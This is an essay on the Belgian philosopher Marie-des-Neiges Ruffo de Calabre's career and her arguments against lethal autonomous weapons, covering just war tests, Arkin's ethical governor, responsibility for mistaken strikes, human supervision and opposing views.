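# Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre: career and thought on military robots

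## Training, posts and publications

Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, born in 1987, is a Belgian philosopher at the University of Namur who works on military ethics. She studies what happens to moral judgement in war when machines take over soldiers' tasks, and in particular whether a weapon should ever fire without a human decision. Her book for general readers is *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* ("Itinerary of a killer robot", 2018). Library and university catalogues list her under a longer family name, Ruffo de Bonneval de la Fare des Comtes de Sinopoli de Calabre, so anyone looking for her academic work will need both names.

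### The weapons and the moral tests

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select a target and fire without human intervention. The French acronym is SALA, the English one is LAWS, and newspapers mostly write "killer robot". In *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre* (2020), an article for the journal *Cahiers de la sécurité et de la justice*, Ruffo separates these weapons from merely automatic ones. A landmine is automatic because it goes off the same way under a soldier or a child. An autonomous device runs its sensor data through a program before it responds, and the response can vary. It becomes a SALA when the program can trigger lethal fire without an operator. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is therefore not a SALA, but a gun turret bolted to a ship might be. Ruffo names three existing systems that a future definition could cover: the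 Phalanx turret, which defends ships against missiles; the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars; and the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas.

They only "could" fall under it because states have not agreed on a legal definition, and small differences in wording change which weapons count. In a July 2020 report, the French members of parliament Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde wrote that a SALA chooses and engages a target alone, "without human intervention", in a changing environment. The French defence ministry quotes the passage in a reading list. *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a 2026 study by master's students at the École de guerre économique in Paris, instead uses "without sufficient human intervention". An operator pressing a confirm button is enough to take a weapon out of the category under the parliamentary wording, but under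 the students' wording it depends on what the operator had the time and knowledge to check.

Diplomats are not close to agreeing on how to regulate autonomous weapons. They are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. Loupia (2026) reports in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* that these states, meeting in Geneva in November 2026, agreed under Russian pressure only to prepare a text by 2028, and that its rules may be optional. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to any weapon, but it has no rule written specifically for them.

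Ruffo judges such weapons by that law and by the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when a war may begin (*jus ad bellum*), how armies may fight it (*jus in bello*), and how it should end and what peace should follow (*jus post bellum*). In a 2017 interview with Sciences humaines, the political scientist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer called just war theory simply the classic name for the ethics of war.

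*Jus post bellum* matters a good deal to Ruffo. The 2020 article compares two ways of treating a defeated Germany. The Treaty of Versailles, together with the crash of 1929, fed a wish for revenge and a new war twenty years later, whereas the Marshall Plan of 1947 helped even the losers to rebuild, with far better results. Ruffo concludes that an army should choose its means with the coming peace in mind. The comparison is about peace terms, though, and supports a conclusion about weapons only by analogy. (Historians also dispute how much of the blame Versailles deserves.)

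Two main tests apply to conduct during the fighting. Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. Proportionality is the duty not to cause harm to civilians that is excessive for the military aim; the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions weighs the expected harm against the "concrete and direct" military advantage. A weapon can fail one test and pass the other. If a system mistakes civilians for fighters and kills them, Ruffo writes, this certainly breaches discrimination. If it hits the right target with so much force that many civilians die, proportionality is in doubt.

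The claim about mistakes is stricter than the law, which forbids directing an attack at civilians but does not treat every honest error as a violation. It is easier to defend as a moral standard for a machine, because whoever deploys the machine can know its error rate in advance. Ruffo holds that a weapon that passed both tests would still have to meet other ethical requirements.

### The doctorate

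Ruffo de Calabre's work on military robots goes back to her doctoral thesis, *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* ("Ethical issues posed by the replacement of humans by robots"), subtitled "The case of autonomous weapons". The University of Namur and the University of Paris IV-Sorbonne jointly awarded the degree on 19 January 2016. Dominique Lambert, a physicist and philosopher of science at Namur, and Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher of technology at the Sorbonne, supervised the thesis.

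Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, presided over the jury. The other members were Nathalie Colette-Basecqz, who teaches criminal law at Namur, the political philosopher Alain Renaut and the robotics engineer Renaud Ronsse. This is a mixed group for a philosophy degree, but the abstract shows that the thesis needed expertise from several fields. Ruffo de Calabre asks whether a robot can be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it, and what technical, algorithmic, legal and ethical constraints anyone trying to build one would meet, especially in an army. She also asks how more autonomous robots would affect the chances of victory and military ethics.

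The thesis covers robots in service, and programmes to make them more autonomous, up to 2015. It stops just before March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players. Ruffo discussed AlphaGo and machine learning in the 2020 article, which is the place to start for her views on learning systems.

In 2017 the thesis won one of the scientific prizes of the IHEDN, the French state's institute for advanced defence studies. Catherine Vincent wrote about it in a portrait of Ruffo in *Le Monde* on 25 March 2019. She says the thesis is 400 pages long and describes Ruffo as a young philosopher who picked "one of the most martial subjects of all". *Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre*, a speaker's page from KIKK, a digital culture festival in Namur, quotes the portrait at some length.

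The back cover of *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* gives a philosophical reason for her choice of subject rather than a biographical one. It describes military robots as among the most ethically troubling uses of robotics so far, and the killer robot as the "emblematic" case of a wider replacement of human beings in their tasks, decisions and duties. In war, questions about ethics and about delegating decisions to a program are matters of life and death. The thesis title also puts replacement first, with weapons as the case. Ruffo seems to have come to the subject through a question about robots in general, although a back cover is weak evidence of how she chose her thesis.

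### Posts

The fullest record of Ruffo's career after 2016 is the biographical note printed with her 2020 article, which lists her positions at the time but not when each began. She was a postdoctoral researcher in ETHICS, a research unit of the Catholic University of Lille, and an associate researcher at CREC, the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan schools, where the French army trains its officers. She taught at the Institut catholique de Paris and at Namur, where she belonged to two research groups, ESPHIN for philosophy and CRIDS for information, law and society. She also sat on the complaints commission of Euro-ISME, the European chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics.

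Six years later, in *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*, an interview with Ruffo that *Le Monde* published on 27 March 2026, Legros (2026) introduces her only as a member of CRIDS. The students at the École de guerre économique also place her at the University of Namur. She may still teach in Paris and have her link with Saint-Cyr, since newspapers rarely print a whole curriculum vitae. Her postdoctorate at Lille has very probably ended, because such contracts seldom last more than a few years. Namur was among her affiliations at both dates, but in 2026 the newspaper listed a centre for law and technology rather than a philosophy group.

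Lille, Paris and Namur are all Catholic universities. The Jesuit connection is at Namur, which Jesuits founded in 1831. The Paris institution named in the 2020 notice is the Institut catholique, which is not a Jesuit house. The Jesuit faculty in Paris is a separate institution, formed in 1974 when a theology faculty from Lyon and a philosophy faculty from Chantilly united, according to its own brochure (Centre Sèvres, 2022). It took the name Facultés Loyola Paris on its fiftieth anniversary, according to jesuits.eu's *Five centuries of Jesuit pedagogy at the service of society's stakeholders*. The two institutions do work together. Institut Catholique de Paris' *L'humanité en milieu numérique* (2026), the programme of a conference on artificial intelligence set for 10 December 2026, lists them separately among its three organisers.

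Ruffo's most notable ties are to the military, through her associate post at Saint-Cyr and through Euro-ISME. The byline of Lambert (2022), in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, also lists the Saint-Cyr centre, alongside Namur, and a notice under it warns that the paper does not state the official position of the French army. An associate post there is evidently compatible with independent opinions. But Ruffo's main conclusion, the rejection of weapons that fire on their own, does not conflict much with the position of the French state, which also opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons.

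### Publications

The first substantial text after the thesis is a chapter for lawyers, *La robotisation de la guerre et la décision militaire* (2017), "The robotisation of war and military decision". It is on pages 437 to 470 of *Intelligence artificielle et droit*, a volume in the series that CRIDS publishes with Larcier in Brussels. Its subtitle, "efficacité et éthique", refers to two questions that the thesis had already considered together: whether robots help an army win, and how they affect its morals.

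*Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* followed in 2018, published by Le Pommier in Paris. In 195 small pages, Ruffo tells the story of a robot and a human who challenge each other, agreeing that the better one will replace the other at war. They consult philosophers, lawyers and soldiers who work on the question, and the reader is left to judge which is the better fighter. The contest suits the subject because part of the case for military robots is comparative, since a machine does not tire or panic, and the format makes Ruffo present the robot's side. Its drawback is that even if the robot is the better fighter, it could still be wrong to hand war over to it.

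Ruffo's next book, on the robotisation of armies, was with the Paris publisher Economica. A footnote in the 2020 article gives its title as *Robotisation militaire : enjeux militaires, éthiques, légaux* and dates it 2019, but still lists it as forthcoming. The article also reuses a passage from the book about a robot that would automatically return fire at snipers. Ruffo expects the tactical gain to be short-lived. The enemy would keep fighting but switch to methods that are safer for the sniper and deadlier for the patrol, such as mines and grenades, and the violence would grow without bringing peace any closer. Ruffo gives no figures to support this forecast, but the argument is still useful because it would count against the robot even if the robot never hit a civilian.

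In the same year, Ruffo gave a talk at the KIKK festival titled "L'IA est-elle le vrai nom de Terminator ?" ("Is AI the real name of Terminator?"). It covered whether autonomous weapons already exist, and the role of AI in decisions to fire and in the launch of nuclear missiles.

The twelve-page article from 2020 is Ruffo's most compact statement of her whole position. She starts from the saying that the end justifies the means and asks whether the scale of the digital revolution leaves a democracy any choice about using AI in war. She answers that it does. She argues that new technologies can threaten ethical principles in new ways but never alter them, so armies must fit their rules of use to those principles. In her view, AI is not *mala in se*, or evil by its nature, since software that recognises human shapes can help rescuers find survivors after a disaster. She judges the same software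 differently in a weapon, and draws the line at letting the weapon fire autonomously. She also lists wider dangers, including an arms race, preventive attacks and a renewed risk of nuclear use.

In the March 2026 interview, Ruffo de Calabre applies the same principles to the AI-assisted strikes in Iran and Gaza, to the question of who answers for them in court, and to the American company Anthropic's refusal to let its models automate lethal attacks. The Belgian branch of Amnesty International reprinted the interview in April. The students at the École de guerre économique list the 2018 book in their bibliography.

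### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Besnier, one of the two thesis supervisors, is well known in France for his writing on transhumanism, which the ETHICS unit at Lille has also studied. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human capacities beyond their present limits. Posthumanism is harder to define. In his preface to Besnier (2023), *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville concedes that usage has not settled how the two words differ. Besnier gives "posthumanism" two senses. It can mean a future in which human beings have disappeared or turned into something else, or a set of values to replace Renaissance humanism. He first met the second sense in a 1999 lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thought that the culture of books and letters belonged to the past.

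Many academics who call themselves posthumanists reject transhumanism. Herbrechter (2025) warns against confusing the two, because transhumanists hope to make humans nearly immortal, while "critical" posthumanists ask what ethics and politics would look like if they did not put humans at the centre.

Besnier is hostile to the transhumanist project. He says its supporters promise to do away with birth as we know it, then with suffering, disease, ageing and finally death, and that removing all of these would remove the human. He denies that they are heirs of the Enlightenment, because they are waiting for a break with humanity, whereas progress would preserve it. He attributes their wish to what the philosopher Günther Anders called Promethean shame, the feeling of being inferior to the things one has made. Besnier fears that posthumanism has a future, and recommends accepting that human beings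 are finite and vulnerable. His argument depends heavily on defining the human by those limits. Someone who rejects that definition can regard a healthy life of two hundred years as still human.

This does not establish Ruffo's opinion of transhumanism. None of the publications described here is about it, and students do not necessarily share their supervisors' views. Transhumanists want to change human beings, whereas Ruffo's thesis is about replacing them with machines, and whether a machine could take over the moral part of a soldier's work along with the rest.

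## Can a machine be a moral agent, and who answers for it?

In the abstract of her thesis, *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots*, Ruffo reasons that when robots replace soldiers, a machine's behaviour takes the place of a person's moral action, which is why she asks about moral agency in robots. She gives no answer in the abstract, but ends it sceptically by asking what we should conclude about the project of building moral robots if no one is infallible. According to the back cover of her 2018 book, people used to ask what computers could not yet do, but the urgent task now is to define what machines should not do.

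Ruffo's plainest answer dates from March 2026. A machine commits no "fault", she told Legros, and it does not "decide" to fire either. To talk as if it did is a mistake of language and a slide into anthropomorphism. (The habit is hard to break. In the 2020 article Ruffo herself warned against AI that would "decide" alone to target and fire.)

Whether she is right depends on how we define a moral agent. The philosopher Peter Asaro gives a minimal definition, an agent that follows a system of ethics in choosing what to do, and a program could meet it. Ruffo needs a stricter definition, on which the agent must also answer for what it does, and it is hard to see what would count as a program doing that.

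### Programming a conscience

The best-known attempt to meet the thin definition in a weapon is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first program that reasons explicitly about ethics. The group later reused the design in healthcare to monitor how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers interact.

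Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out, and it intervenes only when the proposed action is lethal. It first checks that the sensors have classified the target as a combatant with a confidence above a threshold that humans set for the mission. Then it checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking anything close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the module blocks the shot.

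Even if no prohibition rules out an attack, at least one of the mission's rules of engagement must require it, because Arkin thinks a robot should never kill merely because it is allowed to. Finally, the module checks proportionality. It starts with the most effective weapon, looks for the firing position with the least collateral damage, and moves to a less effective weapon if the damage is still too high for the military value of the target. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

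In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin bases his argument for building this partly on how soldiers behave. He cites a US Surgeon General's survey of soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would.

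A robot does not get angry or want to avenge dead friends. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, even if the enemy then destroys it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan point out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that nobody could plead self-defence on a robot's behalf. Self-defence is a common excuse when soldiers kill civilians. Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that there might even be a moral duty to use robots if they turned out to spare more civilians than soldiers do.

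Arkin promises fewer dead civilians, not none, so the fact that robots will make mistakes does not refute him. But his evidence covers only human soldiers, whose conduct the survey documents. The governor was a prototype that had run only in simulation. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps", expects success only in narrow situations and "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium in the meantime.

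The design also assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians, which is the hardest part. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the crucial question about the governor is how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly. If the sensors label a boy with a shovel as a rifleman with high confidence, the robot can kill him even if every later step works as designed.

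Brice Erbland, a French officer, wants to program autonomous weapons with more than the law. His dissertation for the École de guerre in Paris, *Technologies autonomes au combat* (2017), starts from the moment when a soldier decides to shoot to kill. Erbland uses the failings and virtues that soldiers show in combat to derive the minimum moral capacities that would make an autonomous weapon acceptable. He then proposes a "computational ethics" to serve as the weapon's "moral brain". The subtitle calls the combat ethics of future killer robots "improbable", which suggests that he did not think the task would be easy.

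In *Robots tueurs* (2018), Erbland sets the standard that the machine should act at least as well as a human soldier and "reason" for itself on moral matters. He also asks what test could validate such an ethics. This may be the harder problem, because a program can pass any fixed list of cases and fail on the next one.

If either project succeeded, it would produce a weapon that behaves well. That would be a considerable achievement, but the weapon would still not be a moral agent in Ruffo's sense. Arkin agrees, writing that these systems "do not possess moral agency" and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use.

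Arkin and colleagues want a robot to refuse unlawful orders, whereas Ruffo, in the 2020 article, writes about soldiers. She says they must disobey an order to commit a crime against humanity, and that each soldier makes this choice alone, according to conscience. A soldier may go to prison for refusing, a risk that a program does not face when it blocks a shot. Whether a soldier or a program held fire makes no difference to the person spared, but the distinction matters when the weapon fires and kills the wrong people.

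### Three legal answers

In *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo goes through three proposals for settling in advance who would be liable.

One arrangement releases the manufacturer from responsibility at delivery. Ruffo finds the model for it in a 2011 British Ministry of Defence note on remotely piloted drones, which states that the designers have discharged their responsibilities once the aviation authorities certify the aircraft. She supposes that governments might extend this to autonomous weapons, but that is a guess. Certification is also stricter than delivery, since an official has to examine the product and sign for it. Still, officials can only certify what their tests reveal, and the designers may know more.

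Another proposal puts the liability on whoever switches on the autonomous mode. Ruffo attributes it to Arkin and describes a fourth module of the governor that identifies the person who turned the robot on. The module, which Arkin and colleagues call a "responsibility advisor", requires more of the operator than this description suggests. Before a mission, the operator must review every rule that could authorise killing, with an explanation of how the system establishes military necessity, combatant status and proportionality, and tick a box to accept each one. Only a human can override a prohibition, after a warning. Arkin and colleagues also hold responsible whoever wrote the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into code, so on this point they are closer to Ruffo than her summary implies.

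The ticked boxes presuppose rules that a person can read, which is why Arkin and colleagues kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the ethical components. But a weapon built today would very probably recognise its targets with a learned system, and an operator who has accepted every rule may still not know when the recognition fails. Ruffo worries about the same opacity. She writes that some people might be tempted to argue that nobody has to justify what nobody can explain.

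The remaining proposal makes the robot itself liable through a legal fiction called "electronic personality". According to Ruffo, a 2017 report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, went in this direction, and its critics included Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote a treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics. Delvaux was concerned with civil liability (who pays for damage), not weapons. The idea has a precedent, since companies are already legal persons. But a fine on a company costs its owners money and may lead to its directors losing their jobs. A robot owns only what an owner or insurer has set aside for it, so if it were punished, no person would feel the punishment.

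Ruffo does not choose between the three. She argues that they deal only with legal responsibility and leave moral responsibility unchanged. This seems right, because a statute that releases a manufacturer from paying damages does not change whether its engineers knew about a defect.

### Why the peace needs someone to answer

Ruffo's own argument, which she sets out in 2020 and takes up again in the 2026 interview, has four premises.

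1. An autonomous weapon has nobody behind the trigger, but people designed it, ordered it, deployed it and switched it on.
2. Moral responsibility for what the weapon does spreads over all these people and does not vanish.
3. Only human beings can answer for a death, apologise for it or suffer punishment.
4. A lasting peace needs people who do so.

She concludes that an army which hands killing over to machines endangers the peace it is fighting for.

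The first premise is hard to dispute. Ruffo illustrates the second by comparing responsibility to a stubborn dye, which seems diluted along the chain of command but stains whatever it touches. If ten people each do something wrong, each is fully responsible for their own act, regardless of the other nine.

Ruffo notes that the word "responsibility" comes from a verb meaning "to answer". In the Legros interview, she says that only humans can bear criminal responsibility. This is too strong as a statement of law, because France and Belgium both prosecute companies, but it does hold for the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals.

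Ruffo supports the fourth premise by asking what the families of the dead would want. They might receive compensation, but nobody would express remorse or apologise, and she thinks an apology often matters more to people than a conviction. Without one, there is little room for the forgiveness or forgetting that *jus post bellum* requires. She cites no research on victims. The person who apologises also doesn't have to be the one who did the killing. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw ghetto in 1970, though he had spent the Nazi years in exile. A minister could presumably apologise for a machine in the same way.

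Ruffo's argument also has an internal tension. If responsibility never vanishes, the family always has someone to hear from, and the autonomous weapon has taken nothing away from them. To reach her conclusion, Ruffo needs to add that people in a long chain will in practice fail to come forward. She gets close to this in 2026, when she predicts a temptation to blame the machine and asks that each person's part be kept distinct, so that the last people in the chain do not bear all the responsibility. In *Robotisation des armées*, the five-author Economica book, Ceulemans, Dewyn and colleagues (2020) similarly fear that autonomous weapons will push the human agent to the edge of the decision. People in that position find it easy to say that the decision was not theirs. This makes the added premise plausible, but someone would have to check whether armies and ministries behave this way.

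### One mistaken strike

In a hypothetical case, an army sends an autonomous munition to patrol a valley and destroy trucks that carry rocket launchers. A family of five is driving home with drainpipes on the roof of their pickup. The software classifies the truck as a launcher with 93% confidence, above the mission's threshold of 90%, and the munition kills all five.

The designer knew from trials that pipes confused the software and mentioned it in an annex to the manual. The commander never opened the annex, and had lowered the threshold from 95% because the munition kept coming back without firing. The minister wanted the weapon in service by spring and waived the last round of trials. In Ruffo's view, all three are responsible: the designer for burying a known defect, the commander for accepting more risk to civilians in exchange for more strikes, and the minister for sending out a weapon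 without finishing the trials.

None of the three legal answers matches this. Certification would release the designer from responsibility. If the law held whoever pressed the switch responsible, a court would convict an operator who had less to do with the deaths than anyone else. Under electronic personality, an insurance fund would compensate the relatives, but nobody would be named as responsible.

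Each of the three has an excuse. The designer disclosed the defect, the commander relied on an approved weapon, and the minister relied on experts. This is a common form of the objection that when many people share responsibility, no one ends up responsible. Ruffo can answer this objection because the excuses are poor and an inquiry could show it.

If instead the trials had been thorough, the warning about pipes had been on the first page, the threshold had been 99%, and the error had been a freak one, nobody would have done anything wrong, but the family would still be dead. Ruffo's dye would have no wrongdoing to spread from. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because just war requires someone to be responsible for a possible war crime, and it would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible.

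A human gunner could make the same blameless mistake, though, so the lack of a culprit cannot be the whole difference. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, yet feels something no bystander does because he did it. The gunner would be in the driver's position, but nobody is when the munition makes the mistake. If that is what Ruffo means by remorse, it is the best version of the argument, because it applies even when everyone behaved well. It may not outweigh a reduction in deaths, however. If Arkin's robots really did kill half as many families, it would be difficult to tell those spared that they should have run the greater risk so that someone could apologise sincerely.

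In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question and defend killer robots as permissible. They argue from the principles of just war theory rather than by adding up lives saved, so Ruffo could not dismiss their case as the utilitarian arithmetic she rejects in the 2026 interview. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still thinks such targeting unethical, but his objection there rests on the moral foundations of the principle of discrimination, so it would stand even if a named officer answered for every shot.

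## The moral limit on autonomous firing

Ruffo told Legros that a defence system can contain many autonomous functions without raising an ethical problem, and that armies should welcome anything that improves steering or the reading of terrain, because it makes civilians safer. She also accepts software that analyses data and suggests strategies. She objects when a single system both chooses a target and fires at it with no human in between, which she called a red line in 2020 and again in 2026.

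### From the mine to the learning weapon

Ruffo considers even the mine a moral problem, since it goes off under anyone. An army can limit the danger by marking the minefield, warning civilians or putting up a barrier, though the Ottawa convention of 1997 still prohibits anti-personnel mines. An autonomous device's response varies with what its sensors detect, and a barrier offers little protection if the device is a flying munition, so civilians' safety depends on whether the program can recognise them.

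In *Avons-nous le choix d’utiliser l’IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo describes two ways to build an autonomous weapon. Programmers can write its responses into an algorithm, which becomes harder to predict as it gets more complex. Or they can specify only the goal and use machine learning to let the weapon find the means. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. War has no complete set of rules, so a weapon has to learn from examples. Ruffo thinks that armies will probably lack real examples and that simulated ones cannot guarantee a reliable result. An enemy can also alter a few pixels so that the software mislabels an image that looks normal to the eye.

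According to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know in advance who or what the target will be. The same is true of a soldier who lays a mine. The difference between automatic and autonomous weapons therefore matters less morally than it first seems, because either can kill a person nobody chose, though it does change where an army has to look for the fault.

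### Effective human supervision

Ruffo asks for what campaigners call effective human supervision, which requires more than a human somewhere in the process. People must check the data and the proposed targets early enough to change them. They need a solid ethical education, and enough training in the particular algorithms they use to spot errors and gaps. They must also be able to doubt the machine's proposals, and Ruffo thinks this does not come naturally.

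Ruffo de Calabre does not consider a last-moment human veto a sufficient safeguard. By then other people have chosen the data, set the criteria for a target and estimated the harm to civilians. The operator sees the result, often without the reasons for it. If a database lists a building as a barracks but a family moved in last month, live video of the roof will not reveal the mistake, though checking the age of the record might have.

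Ruffo's example of useful doubt is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Oko early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had registered on the sensors as the heat of missile launches. Five missiles were suspiciously few for a nuclear attack, but Ruffo is more interested in why Petrov was able to doubt the alarm. Petrov had studied engineering, while his colleagues, as he put it, were professional soldiers who had learned to obey.

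Ruffo credits Petrov with preventing a third world war, which is probably too strong, since a launch also depended on other people. One success also doesn't show how often trained people doubt a warning at the right moment, and an officer who dismissed a real attack would be an equally vivid example against relying on human judgment. The case does support the narrower claim that a supervisor who knows only what the machine displays has nothing to check it against. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like.

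### Skynet and the arithmetic of false positives

The NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, used a machine-learning program called Skynet in Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it. The program searched telephone data for patterns of behaviour that might indicate a terrorist, and it wrongly flagged a journalist from Al Jazeera. This could happen because a reporter who covers militants has to phone them and travel to meet them. Patrick Ball, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Ruffo is most troubled that the person who reported the journalist's case presented it as a success for the machine.

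She argues that such errors are inherent in the task. If programmers set the software to flag only terrorists, it will miss some of them, but if they set it to catch every terrorist, it will also flag innocent people. This holds whenever some innocent people look like terrorists in the data, and the problem gets much worse when terrorists are rare.

Some invented numbers show how much worse. Suppose that 100 of a million people are fighters. A test catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That sounds excellent, but "everyone else" is 999,900 people, so the test flags about 1,000 innocents along with the 90 fighters. About 92% of the people on the list are innocent. A stricter setting, also invented, might behave like this:

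| Setting | Fighters caught | Fighters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 92% |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | about 10 | about 17% |

The strict setting is far better for the innocent, but it misses half the fighters, and one name in six is still wrong.

Ruffo wants a human expert to check the sorting criteria and make the final distinction, both in drawing up the list and at the moment of firing. On the loose setting, an analyst who spent twenty minutes on each of the 1,090 files would need about nine working weeks and would have to reject eleven names out of twelve. An analyst who rejected a tenth of the list might feel strict but would still pass about 890 innocent people, even if every rejection was correct.

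An army can get far better results from the same test if it first narrows the search from the whole population to, for example, people who visit a weapons depot. But the safety of civilians then depends on how well someone did the narrowing, and the person at the trigger cannot check that.

### Iran and Gaza

In the March 2026 interview, Ruffo says that the growing number of strikes on AI-selected targets already has serious consequences for civilians, however autonomous the systems are. She cites the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February as an example. She says the large number of targets leaves people little time to tell civilians from soldiers.

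She does not explain what part software played at Minab, so the strike on the school is weak evidence about AI. An old map or a hurried officer could lead to the same strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, repeats others' reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza. The point about time does not depend on Minab. If software proposes ten times as many targets, a staff of the same size can give each one only a tenth of the attention.

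On Gaza, Ruffo relies on testimony that intelligence personnel gave to the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call. They said the army decided in advance what ratio of civilian deaths it would accept. Ruffo calls this calculation "cold and cynical", attributes it to a utilitarian view of war, and says it breaches proportionality.

Proportionality itself requires a commander to weigh expected civilian deaths against what the particular strike would achieve, which a fixed ratio ignores. Ten expected deaths might be excessive for an attack on a man who guards a warehouse, and his rank alone can't settle that. Ruffo's objection would be weaker if the ratio were only a ceiling and officers still judged each strike below it.

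People set the ratio in either case. An army could have a human approve every shot, as the red line requires, and still apply that ratio. The evidence from Gaza therefore supports Ruffo's demand for supervision much more than her ban on autonomous firing.

### If the machine were reliable

Most of the reasons Ruffo gave Legros concern faults. Data go out of date, programmers make mistakes, enemies hack the system, and feedback loops can make a complex system behave unexpectedly. Better engineering would weaken nearly all of these reasons. Hacking is the hardest fault to prevent because opponents adapt, so a good record in trials is poor evidence that a system will resist it. Soldiers also make mistakes, so faults count against the machine only if it does worse than soldiers do. Ruffo offers no figures for that comparison.

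Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than any soldier and nobody could hack it, the argument that a lasting peace needs someone to answer for the dead would still apply, whatever its other difficulties. The forecast that snipers who face automatic return fire will switch to mines and grenades would also hold.

Ruffo mentions another argument that does not depend on errors, though she raises it about drones. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf based the right to kill in war on reciprocity, meaning that each side may kill because the other may too. A fighter who faces a machine has nobody to shoot back at. But this is just as true when a pilot steers the drone from another continent, so anyone who accepts the argument should also object to remote-controlled firing, which Ruffo's limit permits.

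One of Ruffo's worries grows as the weapons improve. In a mock sales pitch, she advertises a swarm of autonomous weapons as "ecological", because it recognises humans and spares nature, and as proportionate, because it captures a city by killing the population while leaving the buildings intact. Accurate recognition would make such a massacre easier, and very few people would have to agree to it. Ruffo argues that even if a careful army would never use the weapon that way, others will get hold of whatever it develops.

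These arguments give the red line some support that better engineering cannot remove. But they are easier to dispute than the arithmetic of false positives, and neither Skynet nor Minab strengthens them.

### Is there a consensus?

Ruffo told Legros that a consensus is forming among researchers in the ethics of war that AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons are contrary to the principles of a just war. She names no researchers or survey.

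Müller and Simpson (2015) take the opposite side in *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*. They think autonomous weapons could greatly reduce death and suffering in war. Other things being equal, they think failing to develop them would be negligent, as it would be to send infantry out without helmets. They would regulate the weapons through national licensing bodies, an international agency that sets technical standards, and war crimes law that also covers manufacturers who release a substandard system.

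Under their strict conditions, the weapon must reduce the risk to both soldiers and civilians, and it must beat humans at distinguishing targets and keeping harm proportionate. Müller and Simpson thought some weapons could soon manage this against tanks, which have a distinctive heat signature and no civilian use. The military must also have an overriding reason to automate, because a remotely operated weapon protects soldiers equally well and keeps human judgement. For instance, the fight might be too fast for people, the radio link might fail, or a swarm might be too large for anyone to control.

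Müller and Simpson acknowledge the main weakness of their plan. A country at war wants to protect its own soldiers and has little interest in protecting foreign civilians, so it will be tempted to shift the risk from the soldiers to the civilians. *Multitudes*, the French journal that published the article, added a note that it did not share their optimism about international regulation. Müller and Simpson thought the essential structures could be set up by 2020, but states have still not done so in 2026.

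The 2015 article shows that informed philosophers could start from the same two tests, discrimination and proportionality, and reach a different answer, though it cannot refute a claim about where opinion was heading in 2026. Without an agency to enforce the article's conditions, its practical disagreement with Ruffo is smaller than it looks. The two positions would differ over a weapon that a competent regulator had tested and found better than soldiers.

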